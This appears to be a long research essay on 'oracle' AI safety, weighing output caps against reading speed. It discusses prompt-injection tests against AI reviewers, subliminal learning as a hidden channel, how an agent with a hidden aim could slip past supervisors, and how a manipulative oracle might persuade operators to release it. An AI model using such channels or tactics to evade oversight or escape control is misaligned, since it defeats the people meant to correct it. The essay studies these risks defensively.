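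In projects that had pull requests written by AI and by people, a person took part in reviewing about 30 percent of the AI-written ones and 31 percent of the others, so these figures don't suggest that people neglect code because an AI wrote it. The main difference was that 26 percent of human reviewers' comments on AI-written pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix an error, compared with 2 percent on pull requests written by people. The records are an imperfect measure of reading, because a maintainer may read a change without commenting on it, or comment "thanks" without reading it.

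Some people read AI-written code more thoroughly than other code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers took 11.8 percent more rounds to review AI-generated code. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that studies using much the same data disagree about whether AI-written changes take more effort to review, depending on which agents and projects they include. The evidence therefore shows that an approval is a poor sign that anyone has read what an AI system wrote, though it doesn't show that nobody reads it.

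### When another program reads the answer first

The first reader of an AI's answer is often another AI. Anthropic has a team of agents examine nearly every pull request before a person decides whether to accept it. Before this system, 16 percent of pull requests got substantive comments, compared with 54 percent afterwards. In one case, the agents found that a one-line change would have stopped users from logging in to a service. The change looked routine and would normally have been approved quickly, and the engineer later said they wouldn't have caught the problem themselves.

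A program that reads an answer first can help a person who then reads it too. But a person who sees only the program's report can learn no more about the answer than the report contains. The program takes in the whole answer at machine speed, so the person's reading speed doesn't limit how the answer can affect the program.

Text can take control of a program that reads it. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or file, and an AI agent may follow them instead of its user's instructions. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 such attacks ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three of Anthropic's models running in auto mode, which uses an automatic reviewer. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.8 percent succeeded with a similar reviewer on, and 19 percent when the model had full access and no reviewer. OpenAI had released a new version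 of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results, so these figures may no longer apply.

An oracle could put instructions of this kind in an answer that it expected another program to read. The results suggest that good defenses can stop most known attacks, and in Anthropic's tests a program was much better than people at spotting dangerous commands. But even if programs are no easier to fool than people, there is still a case against relying on the reader limit here, because a program can act on details that a person would never have noticed.

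Experiments on "subliminal learning" show that this can happen even when the text looks meaningless. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original work by Cloud and colleagues (2025). The researchers tell a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, for example, and then have it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They remove any output that contains anything except numbers in the right format, and train a "student" model on the rest. The student never sees the instruction about cats, but when asked for its favorite animal, it may answer "cat" much more often than before. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and in a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B.

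A person could read every number in the training data and learn nothing about cats, because the bias that the student picks up is small and spread across the whole set, so it looks like noise. If each of 10,000 lists had ten three-digit numbers, the data would hold about a million bits, and naming one animal out of 1,000 takes only 10 bits. The machine's term in the inequality is therefore greater than zero here, even though people have inspected all the data.

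The effect depends on which numbers the teacher favors, not just on the number of bits. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), the researchers drew new numbers at random with the same frequencies as the teacher's, which broke any link between one number and the next. The new lists still passed on 40 to 92 percent of the effect. They then swapped the frequencies among numbers with the same number of digits, so that the entropy stayed the same but different numbers became common. In five of six comparisons, the effect fell almost to the level of the control group. A person has no way of knowing how the teacher's preferences for certain numbers will affect another model.

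The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it depends heavily on a training method called LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on to it. The effect disappeared when they retrained the whole model instead. With a medium-sized add-on, the share of a student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 9 percent to 50 percent, but it was only 13 percent when the researchers removed the standard opening instruction used in training. They found no effect for dolphins, or in another open model, Llama 3.1.

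Later experiments found subliminal learning in other settings. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge model that preferred one animal scored another model's outputs, and the second model learned from the scores alone. The judge's preference clearly carried over in 18 of 48 test conditions. An answer that is only a score from 0 to 10 holds at most 3.5 bits, but 10,000 such answers can hold 35,000. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that training on number lists also changed how models represent images. The representations moved about 5 percent toward the teacher model's trait, and hardly moved when the teacher had no trait.

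The transmission from these teachers was not deliberate, and a favorite animal is much simpler than a plan to escape. No one knows whether a capable system could use this channel on purpose to convey something complicated. But the results weaken one precaution for oracles, the reset after each answer. If developers train the next version on the current version's answers, some of the current version's dispositions might survive the reset, even if people have checked every answer and found it harmless.

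### How much control people keep

People who don't read every answer can still decide what the system works on, stop it, and check some of its work. According to usage data that Wu and colleagues cite, experienced users of Claude Code turn on automatic approval more often than beginners but also interrupt the agent more often. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88 percent of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. On this view, the person stays in charge in the same way that a company's owner does without reading every email the staff send.

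Choosing goals gives a person real control, but it doesn't take many bits. A 200-word instruction holds about 1,100 bits, so if the resulting program holds 80,000, the instruction can account for only a small part of it. Most of the rest is constrained, because the program has to work and much of it follows common practice. But the instruction leaves open any detail the person didn't think to mention, such as whether to change a database's default password.

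People who supervise agents also tend to watch for certain mistakes. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65 percent of developers said they stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34 percent because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Watching for these problems should catch an agent that is honestly confused, but one with a hidden aim could avoid detection by doing the assigned task well and pursuing its aim only through details that nobody specified.

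An approval can convey at most one bit from the person to the machine, and in practice it conveys much less. If people approve 97 percent of requests to take single actions, each decision conveys about 0.19 bits on average. With 39 percent of plans rejected, a decision about a plan conveys about 0.96 bits, as much as five decisions about single actions. Asking people less often, about larger questions, may therefore leave them with more control than asking them constantly.

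Sampling works better against frequent problems than rare ones. An agent that writes 370 bits per second for eight hours produces about 10.7 million bits. A person who spends one hour a day reading a random selection takes in about 79,000 bits, or 0.7 percent. If the agent does one harmful thing, the person has a 0.7 percent chance of reading about it. If it does a hundred in different places, the chance of reading about at least one is 52 percent. If the person recognizes a problem only 13.6 percent of the time, as Anthropic's testers did, the chance of catching any of the hundred falls to about 10 percent. Someone whose only job was to look for problems would probably do better.

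People can improve these odds by choosing what to read. The engineer who runs several sessions at once reviews Claude's work himself when it affects other teams. If only 1 percent of a day's output could do serious harm, a person who knew which 1 percent could read it in about 80 minutes. But they would have to identify it without reading the rest, and the one-line change that would have stopped users from logging in looked routine.

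An audit also needs a record, and it usually comes after the event. Only 20 percent of the developers in the survey said they logged or audited their agents' actions. A later check can undo a bad edit to a file, but it can't recall an email or make a leaked password secret again. More developers, 53 percent, restricted what their agents could access. This protects them even from answers that nobody reads, because an agent with less access has fewer ways to act on what it receives.

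## When an explicit restriction adds anything to reading speed

When somebody does read an oracle's answer, the output cap and the reader's speed both limit the same message, and only the tighter limit matters. If the cap allows C bits and the reader takes in r bits per second for T seconds, the cap makes a difference only when

C < r × T

The calculations below use a reading speed of 30 bits per second, which is near the bottom of Zheng and Meister's range for reading and somewhat above the average reader's 22 bits per second. At that speed, a person reads a 5-bit answer in a sixth of a second and 1,800 bits in a minute. In eight hours without a break, they read about 864,000 bits (108 kilobytes), or a book of nearly 600 pages.

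### Where the two limits cross

The table shows how long it takes to read everything a cap allows, assuming 5 bits per word and 300 words per page.

| What the oracle may output | Bits | Time needed at 30 bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" or "no" | 1 | 0.03 seconds |
| One of 32 listed answers | 5 | 0.17 seconds |
| One of a million listed answers | 20 | 0.67 seconds |
| Up to 500 words | 2,500 | 83 seconds |
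| Up to 10 pages | 15,000 | 8 minutes |
| Up to 300 pages | 450,000 | 4 hours |

Someone with ten minutes to read can take in 18,000 bits, or about 12 pages. A 20-page cap adds no restriction for that reader, while a 6-page cap halves the limit. The exact reading speed matters little for short caps. A cap becomes the tighter limit below 4 pages at 10 bits per second and below 40 pages at 100 bits per second, and a 5-bit answer is far shorter than either.

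If the ten minutes have to cover 12 questions, a cap on answer length restricts the oracle more than reading speed does only if it is below one page per answer. A tight cap also slows down the exchange, because the reader spends most of the time asking. Suppose it takes 20 seconds to think of a question and type it. If the oracle must choose each answer from a list of 32, the reader can ask about 30 questions in ten minutes and gets about 150 bits. Ten minutes of uninterrupted reading could convey 120 times as much.

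A cap and slow reading can also reinforce each other. Under a 500-word cap, an oracle could still exceed 2,500 bits by filling its answer with unpredictable strings. But a person who spends 83 seconds reading the answer takes in only about 2,500 bits, assuming that denser text slows them down accordingly.

### Limiting the speed but not the total

Reading speed doesn't limit how many hours people spend reading. An official may give a 300-page report ten minutes today and come back to it next month, or a colleague may read the rest. A 12-page cap would make no difference to the first reading, but it would leave nothing new for the later ones.

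A commenter on *How to safely use an optimizer* worried about an oracle sending a kilobyte of information. The oracle would need about 8,000 questions to send that much by answering or refusing each one. A person reading ordinary prose takes in the same amount in four and a half minutes.

A cap on each answer doesn't limit the total either. Zheng and Meister open their review with the game Twenty Questions, in which 20 yes/no answers are enough to single out one of about a million things. With Q questions, C bits per answer and T seconds of reading altogether, the total is at most

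the smaller of Q × C and r × T

so designers have to limit Q as well as C. If they allow 100 questions with 32 possible answers each and then retire the oracle, it can convey at most 500 bits, however long people study its answers. To get the same total from slow reading alone, they would have to stop everyone after 17 seconds.

Researchers met a similar problem with quantilizers, systems that choose at random from the best few percent of a set of actions, such as those a person might plausibly take. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes Jessica Taylor's proof that choosing from the top 10 percent has at most 10 times the expected cost of choosing from the whole set. It also notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The first result holds because a system choosing from the top fraction q picks any particular action at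 most 1/q times as often as it would when choosing from the whole set, a rule Carey (2019) states formally in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* Over six choices from the top 10 percent, a particular sequence can become up to a million times as likely as it would be if each choice came from the whole set.

Bits from separate answers contribute to one result only if the oracle chooses the answers to produce that result, or if the answers happen to favor it. Two lists that are each safe alone can still be dangerous together. An oracle that gives the same advice every morning for a year, however, has made only one choice.

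How quickly the bits arrive may also matter. One participant in an online discussion suggested setting different limits for different periods, because 1,000 hostile bits in a minute are probably more dangerous to a person than 1,000 spread over a year. Between answers, people can forget things, check facts and talk to colleagues, though nobody has measured how much this helps.

### Adding up 1.2 billion readers

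In September 2026, OpenAI said it had 1.2 billion weekly users. If everyone using a service of that size read its answers for ten minutes a week, each person would take in at most 18,000 bits, and together they would take in up to 21.6 trillion bits, or 2.7 terabytes. Even if the service could answer only yes or no, and each person asked one question a week, the total could reach 1.2 billion bits.

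These totals are upper limits, because people who read the same text add nothing to each other's bits. If M1 to Mn are the messages to n readers, their joint entropy satisfies

H(M1, …, Mn) ≤ H(M1) + … + H(Mn)

and the two sides are equal only if the messages are independent.

The total that all readers read also matters only for outcomes they bring about together. If people ask what to cook for dinner, a bad answer affects one household, so the relevant limit is how much one person reads. The messages can be added together if readers pool what they have learned, or if their actions combine in an election, a market or a bank run.

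Suppose 10 million people ask the service whether it is worth standing in line to vote. Half of them prefer one candidate and half the other. The service answers "yes" to the first candidate's supporters and "no" to the second's, and 2 percent of each group change their plans as a result. The first candidate gains 100,000 votes and the second loses 100,000, so the margin moves by 200,000.

The answers hold 10 million bits if counted separately. But given the users' existing preferences, the service chose only which candidate to help, so it contributed 1 bit. Neither a yes/no cap nor slow reading would have prevented this. Designers would have to limit how many people consult the same oracle or its copies, or keep it away from questions on which many people's actions combine. Such a uniform bias may be a more immediate concern than a billion personalized messages, since Hackenburg, Tappin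 and colleagues (2025) found in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* that personalization adds less to current models' persuasiveness than training and prompting do.

### Checking the answers before the oracle chooses

With a fixed list, people can judge the answers beforehand, when no oracle has yet picked one out for its effect.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also suggest limiting length to less than that of the shortest message that could be dangerous, but only a list makes it possible to check each answer. At half an hour per answer, reviewers can check a list of 32 in 16 hours, and one person can check 1,000 in about 12 working weeks. A reader takes in 50 characters in under two seconds, but a 50-character limit still allows about 2^50 sensible messages, at one bit per character. Checking one every second would take 36 million years.

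The reviewers have to consider each answer together with the question. For 100 questions with 32 possible answers each, they have 3,200 combinations to check, which takes 1,600 hours at half an hour per combination. An organization might do this for a few important decisions a year, but it is unlikely to do it for everyday questions.

Checking a list of possible answers is also easier than spotting manipulation in free text. In an online debate about AI persuasion, one participant argued that recognizing a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing one. If so, people reading free text from an oracle much more capable than themselves would usually miss the manipulation. When people write the list themselves, the oracle can't manipulate them through the wording, so they only have to worry about which answer it picks.

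The oracle can still manipulate through the answers it picks. The same debate covered an attacker who thinks of several natural things to say and always sends the one that most favors a certain conclusion. Every message looks normal, but the bias accumulates, and the victim never sees the messages the attacker rejected. With a fixed list, reviewers can see the rejected answers too. Suppose half the answers on each list favor the conclusion, and the oracle picks one of those 20 times in a row. If it were equally likely to pick either kind, the chance of this would be about one in a million. The reviewers would know the pattern was not due to chance, but they would still have to work out whether the oracle was biased or the conclusion was correct.

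### Choosing from eight answers or from 2^2500

An oracle that answers in free text can search for the wording that would push a particular reader most strongly toward the oracle's goal. If it must choose from a list of eight answers, it has only eight options to search, whereas 500 words of ordinary prose give it about 2^2500. Slow reading barely restricts this search, because a person who stops after one minute can still receive any of 2^1800 messages.

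Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, calculated how much a choice of this kind can gain. They were studying how language models learn from people's preferences, but they treat the problem as picking from many candidates. The candidates' true scores are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The average gain over a random pick is at most σ√(2K), where K measures how far the selection departs from picking at random. For a choice among N equally likely candidates, K is at most the natural logarithm of N, so

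average gain ≤ σ√(2 ln N)

This gives limits of about 2σ for 8 answers, 3.7σ for 1,024 and 59σ for 2^2500. The limit for eight is higher than necessary, since the actual average for the best of eight is 1.4σ. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) cites a tighter bound on K for the best of n random candidates, ln n − (n − 1)/n, which lowers the limit for eight to about 1.6σ.

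The limit on an oracle's gain grows much more slowly than the number of bits in its answer. An oracle choosing among 2^2500 texts has 833 times as many bits as one choosing among eight, but the limit on its gain is only 29 times as high. That limit is 59 standard deviations, and no real reader could be pushed that far, because complete persuasion is the maximum.

An oracle also has to know which texts work. Aouad and colleagues prove that the gain can't exceed

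σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM))

where M is the number of comparisons between answers that the system has learned from, and p is the fraction of possible answers that suit the question. Even if every answer suits the question (p = 1) and the system has seen a billion comparisons, the limit is 6.5σ. That is about three times the limit for eight answers. In this model a cap looser than about 31 bits would add nothing, because the oracle wouldn't know enough to use the extra freedom.

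This is a better argument against moderately tight caps than slow reading is, and it has some experimental support. Aouad and colleagues had a large model stand in for human judges and trained smaller models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. Their formula explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the results. But the proof assumes that learning about one text reveals nothing about any other. An oracle that understood its reader could predict the effect of an untried text, so designers shouldn't rely on the 31-bit figure.

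A bell curve also leaves out answers that work like a password and have no effect unless they are exactly right. Suppose only one text in 10^700 would make a particular reader release the oracle. There are about 10^752 500-word texts, so roughly 10^52 of them would work. As Wahi notes, whether sampling finds a rare exploit depends on how rare it is and how many samples the system draws. An oracle that tried texts at random would never find one, but an oracle that could deduce what to write might. A list of eight answers that people wrote for another purpose would almost certainly not contain one.

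The restriction has a cost, because the limit on the gain is the same when the oracle is looking for the most helpful answer.

An oracle can give a long answer while having little choice about what it says. Guaranteed Safe AI is a family of proposals for checking an AI's output against a mathematical model of the world and a set of safety rules. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests also requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that solution or decline to answer. That choice carries at most one bit, which leaves no room to hide a message, even if the solution fills 300 pages and takes four hours to read. If uniqueness is too difficult to prove, the article suggests limiting the entropy of the AI's choice among solutions.

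### When slow reading makes a cap pointless

An opponent of caps could start from the premise in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* that an oracle influences the world only through its user. If the user is slow, the opponent might say, restricting the oracle as well is a waste of effort. This is correct under the following conditions:

- The cap allows at least as many bits as people will take in during all the time they ever spend on the answer.
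- If several answers or readers can contribute to the same outcome, the caps together allow at least as much as all those people will read.
- Nothing acts on the answer except people who have read it.
- The cap limits only the length of the answer. It doesn't come with a list that people have checked or otherwise reduce the oracle's choice to a few options.

A 20-page limit on answers meets all four conditions if the reader spends ten minutes on the text, reads it only once, and then deletes it. Many ordinary length limits probably come close. Armstrong and O'Rourke's 5-bit lists meet the first condition only if people look at each answer for less than a sixth of a second. Even restricting answers to a list of a million options would be redundant only if the reader looked at the answer for less than two-thirds of a second.

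When the conditions do hold, part of the protection comes from the limited reading time, which somebody has to enforce. A rule that an official must hand back a 300-page report after ten minutes is as much an explicit restriction as a cap of 12 pages.

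## What experiments show about answer length and influence

An output cap is supposed to make an oracle safer partly because a shorter answer gives it fewer words to influence people with. Nobody has tested this on a system that was trying to escape. But researchers have measured how far current language models can shift people's opinions, and a few have varied how much the models write.

### One message or a whole conversation

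Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, which appeared in *Science* in December 2025 and involved 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a language model that was trying to change their mind, then rated the statement again. The conversations averaged nine minutes. The effect is the difference in final ratings between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

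Some participants read a single 200-word message instead of having a conversation. A message by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, while a conversation with it moved them by about 9. For GPT-4.5, the message moved them by 6.9 points and the conversation by 10.5. A 200-word message holds about 1,100 bits and takes less than a minute to read at average speed, so it had about two-thirds of the conversation's effect in about a tenth of the time. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

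The models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims. Across persuasion strategies, each additional claim in a conversation was associated with an extra 0.30 points of opinion change. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would make 22.5 claims and move opinions by 15.9 points, or by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed.

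The number of claims explained 44 percent of the variation in persuasiveness across all the versions tested. Part of that may be due to the quality of the claims, because a model that produces more claims may also produce better ones.

### Making an AI write less

A more direct test is to restrict the same AI and measure how much influence it loses. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, as part of four experiments with 6,923 people. They compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, researched them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000, but the AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than they did.

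The AI normally replied within a second and wrote 294 words per message. In one experiment, the researchers limited it to the debaters' pace, so it wrote about 55 words per message and waited about 92 seconds before replying. It then did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours practicing against it and studying its replies. It moved opinions by about 9.7 points, 4.2 fewer than the unrestricted AI.

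The restriction cut the AI's text in a conversation of between six and seven messages from about 1,900 words to 350, or from roughly 10,500 bits to 1,900. The average person can read 1,900 words in eight minutes, so the restriction was far tighter than the limit set by reading speed. Cutting the text by more than 80 percent reduced the AI's influence by only about 30 percent. Some of that reduction may have come from the wait for replies, since the experiment changed length and speed together.

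The restriction reduced the number of factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. If persuasion increases by the same amount each time the number of claims doubles, that amount is about 2.6 points in these results. This kind of relationship closely fitted the results across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. But the number of claims doesn't fully explain persuasiveness. The coached debaters made only about 4.6 claims per conversation (estimated from a reported increase of 1.6 claims, or 54 percent), yet they were as persuasive as an AI that made 12.

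Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, found no loss of influence when they roughly halved the length of a language model's replies. They had the model argue against conspiracy theories with American adults who believed them. In the first experiment, with 1,290 participants, asking the model for the shortest replies that would still persuade cut its text from 1,226 words per conversation to 588. Belief fell by 13.8 points with the short replies and 10.9 with the long ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

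In a second experiment, with 903 participants, a single message tailored to the person's own reasons had about 79 percent of the effect of a full conversation, with a plausible range of 58 to 101 percent. Content mattered more than length. A model told to persuade without facts or arguments lowered belief by only 3.8 points.

These findings are compatible with the debating experiment. Its short replies still contained 17.7 claims per conversation, compared with 26.2 in the long ones. At 2.6 points per doubling of claims, that difference would lead to a loss of about 1.5 points, and the experiment could not reliably detect a loss smaller than 6 or 7.

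*Personalized to Persuade* (2026), which tested shorter chatbot answers, reports no relationship between length and persuasion among 407 readers. But the answers averaged about 98 words in some groups and 119 in others, a difference too small to reveal much. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) found that longer arguments were generally better at persuading other language models, especially on questions with an objective answer.

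Much of the influence fades within months. When Hackenburg, Wagner and their colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. Costello and his colleagues measured belief only right after the exchange. Fading is reassuring about elections that are months away, but much less so about an operator who needs to stay persuaded only long enough to take a single action, such as opening a door.

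Participants in the debating study were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Even readers with plenty of time to read an oracle's answer can therefore fail to reject the false parts.

### Changing what people do

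An oracle trying to get released would need someone to act, and changing people's opinions may not be the best way to get them to do so. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. After conversations averaging seven minutes, people were more likely to sign than a control group, by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

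The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Of eight strategies, giving information about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting people to sign. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the others. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, while opinions changed most among those who didn't.

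So the link between more claims and more persuasion may not hold for actions. Very little text might be enough to get an operator to do something they already half want to do. However, the petition experiments didn't vary length, and signing a petition requires almost nothing of the signer.

The researchers who studied debating also tested donations. They used a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, and told it to give concrete facts about what a donation would achieve. People who talked with the AI gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than a control group, and people who talked with professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

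### Verdicts and autocomplete

Some of the clearest evidence about very short answers comes from older experiments. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people looked at 12 faces and judged whether the group was more happy or more sad. They then saw an AI's verdict on the same faces and could change their answer. They switched 32.7 percent of the time when the AI's verdict differed from theirs and 0.3 percent when it matched.

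The verdict had only two possible values and came with no argument. If the AI disagreed with people half the time, its verdict carried 1 bit, of which about 0.18 bits reached their final answers. Even so, people reversed a third of the judgments it contradicted. The task was unfamiliar and nothing depended on the result, so they had little reason to stick to their own judgments. They would probably defer less on a question they knew well.

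Brief advice can also influence people after it stops. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people classified images in a simulated medical diagnosis task, with recommendations from a fictitious AI that made systematic errors. When the researchers took the recommendations away, people kept making the same errors.

Autocomplete suggestions are short too, and they become part of what a person is writing. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that favored one side. The assistant changed the opinions they expressed in their posts and in a survey afterwards.

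Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues found the same effect in two later experiments, published in March 2026. The experiments had 2,582 participants in total, and the attitudes of those who used the assistant moved toward the AI's position, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, even when people didn't accept the suggested text. That is about 12.5 points out of 100, as large as the effect of many of the AI conversations. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* adds that the suggestions influenced people more than ready-made arguments did, and that warning people about the bias didn't help.

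One possible reason is that suggestions change which ideas people consider. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how people who write with an AI stop searching their memory for ideas and start evaluating the ones it offers. Longer suggestions seem to influence the text itself somewhat more. In *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), the AI's impact on the finished text scored 5.91 when it suggested paragraphs and 5.07 when it suggested sentences. But someone writing a post may see dozens of suggestions, so even short ones can add up to as many bits as a long message. The surveys came right after the writing, so they don't measure how long the change in attitude lasts.

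People who want advice may follow it without being given an argument. In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024), 41 people played 12 games of *Diplomacy*, a board game about alliances and betrayal, with advice from an AI. They accepted its recommended moves more often than its suggested messages to other players, and novices accepted both more often than experienced players did. Players may have accepted messages less often partly because a message has to sound like the person sending it. Still, a low-bandwidth oracle's answer would be more like a recommended move than a political conversation.

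### Chess advice from someone who may be lying

In most of these experiments, the AI was either trying to persuade or biased. An oracle's operators would face a harder problem, because they wouldn't know whether it was trying to help or harm them. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy, Häggström and Armstrong, 2021) proposes studying this problem with chess, where programs already play far better than people.

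One player would get advice from an oracle chosen at random, and the opponent would get none. A friendly oracle would try to help the advised player win, and a hostile one would try to make that player lose. The player would know the odds of getting each type but not which one they had. A hostile oracle would be likely enough that a player who always followed the advice would do worse than one who always ignored it.

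A hostile oracle can't recommend obvious blunders, because the player would stop listening. It has to recommend moves that look good now but turn out badly later. A friendly oracle can also have trouble. The best move may look strange to a weaker player, and a hostile oracle can say anything a friendly one can, so the friendly oracle might have to recommend a slightly worse move that the player can understand.

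The proposal is to train the player and both oracles over millions of games and find out how low the chance of a friendly oracle must be before the player learns to ignore advice. A threshold of 40 percent would be worse news for oracle safety than one of 20 percent. People could later take the player's place.

Miller and colleagues also wanted to know how the length of the oracle's messages affects the result. An oracle could name one move, name several, or give reasons. If there are about 32 possible moves, naming one takes 5 bits, while 100 words of explanation would add about 550. The explanation might help a friendly oracle prove itself or a hostile one deceive the player, and comparing the versions would show which effect was stronger. A perfectly rational player who knew the odds would never do worse on average with an oracle, because they could ignore it. Real people might do worse,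 so the games with human players would be a better test of manipulation.

Members of LessWrong later tried something similar with people as the advisers. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes the first game, in which Alex, a fairly weak player, faced a somewhat stronger computer program. Three better players advised Alex in a group chat. Zane was honest, and the other two wanted Alex to lose.

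Alex won, but afterwards put a 70 percent probability on one of the liars being the honest adviser. That liar had given mostly good advice to build trust and planned to betray Alex later, but the computer played so badly that the liar never got the chance. The liar also made up a danger to Alex's queen to argue against a move Zane had recommended. A chess program later showed that the danger was real, so the lie may have saved the game. Alex also rejected a strong move from Zane because it looked suspicious.

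Alex had concentrated on judging the moves rather than the advisers, and found it much easier to tell whether a suggested move was good than to think of one. This is encouraging for designs in which people check answers before acting on them. But Alex doubted that this approach would work if the advisers were much further ahead.

The second game supports that doubt. A beginner with three strong advisers, two of them liars, was losing track of the notation and running out of time. One liar suggested capturing a piece. The honest adviser insisted it was a terrible blunder, but the player made the capture immediately and soon lost. The advisers could hardly discuss anything beyond the next move or two, so they argued from general principles, and the honest adviser's arguments sounded no better than the others'.

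The fatal suggestion was a single move, or about 5 bits. Having little time to read didn't protect the player, because it also left little time to take in the warning. A tight limit on reading can therefore make a short piece of bad advice more dangerous. Zane writes in a later comment on *Deception Chess* that there were only two games. They illustrate how deception can work, but not how often it succeeds.

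### What the results imply about K

Designers of a low-bandwidth oracle need to know K, the length of the shortest dangerous message. None of the experiments found a length at which influence disappears, and the face-judging task shows that even a single bit can influence people. This doesn't mean K is one bit, because changing someone's mind about a picture is harmless and provides little evidence about whether one word could get an oracle released.

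Averages are also the wrong measure for an oracle with only one operator to persuade. An average shift of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10, or that one person in ten moved by 100 and the rest didn't move. Costello and colleagues report that, among people who had considered their conspiracy theory more likely true than false, 17 percent considered it more likely false after a single message, compared with 1.5 percent of the control group. But the model was arguing for the better-supported side and had plenty of evidence to use, which might not be true of an oracle arguing for its own release.

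Experiments of this size also can't show that an answer is safe. If no disaster happens in n independent trials, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the probability of one is below about 3/n. Even if all 76,977 people in the *Science* study had been oracle operators and none had done anything disastrous, the risk could still be as high as about 1 in 26,000. A 10-bit cap might require evidence that a random answer is dangerous less than one time in a billion, which would take about 3 billion trials.

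The people and systems in the experiments also differed from the ones that matter for K. Participants were paid volunteers with little at stake, so they may have been easier to persuade than a trained operator with colleagues to consult. The models were far weaker than the oracles people worry about. From their results, Hackenburg and colleagues predicted that a model with ten times the computing power of the largest in 2025 would move opinions by only 1.6 points more, but it would be a guess to extend that trend to a system that understands its reader far better than any current model does. The models also argued for positions the researchers had assigned, while a hostile oracle could look for whatever would work on one particular person.

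Designers can therefore use experiments to reject a proposed cap but not to approve one. If a 50-word message gets people to do something dangerous in a test, K is no larger than the information in that message. If the message fails, a more capable oracle might still write a different 50-word message that succeeds.

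## Putting the limit in a checker, a selection rule or a delay

Nobody knows how short a dangerous message could be, so some designs are meant to protect people without relying on a length limit. A checker can keep the oracle's text away from people and show them only a verdict. When people need the text itself, a selection rule can leave the oracle almost no choice about what the text contains, or a delay can give people more time to examine it.

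### From a proof of any length to one bit

Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, a page from a wiki on AI alignment, leads up to a checker through a dialogue between Alice and Bob. Alice wants an AI that only answers questions, and Bob keeps finding ways it could do harm if its goals are wrong. She seals it in a chamber on the Moon with a single radio link, and he wonders whether it could alter the radio signal through the currents in its circuits. She runs it inside three layers of simulation and doesn't tell it that people exist, but it might deduce a lot from its own code. She then limits its answers to a few bits, sent at a fixed time, and proposes asking it which of two policies would better protect the world from dangerous AI. Bob replies that it could pick the policy that leads to a hostile AI later.

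Alice's final design works as follows:

1. People choose a theorem in advance and write it in the language of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), a standard set of axioms for mathematics.
2. The oracle writes a proof, which can be as long as it likes.
3. A verifier checks the proof and outputs 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't.
4. People see only that digit, and thermite destroys the verifier.

An ordinary yes/no oracle can lie in either direction, but this one can mislead only by withholding a proof. If the theorem has no proof, the verifier outputs 0 whatever the oracle writes. If the theorem has a proof, the oracle can supply it or withhold it. If 60 out of 100 theorems were provable, the oracle would have at most 60 bits of choice, one for each provable theorem.

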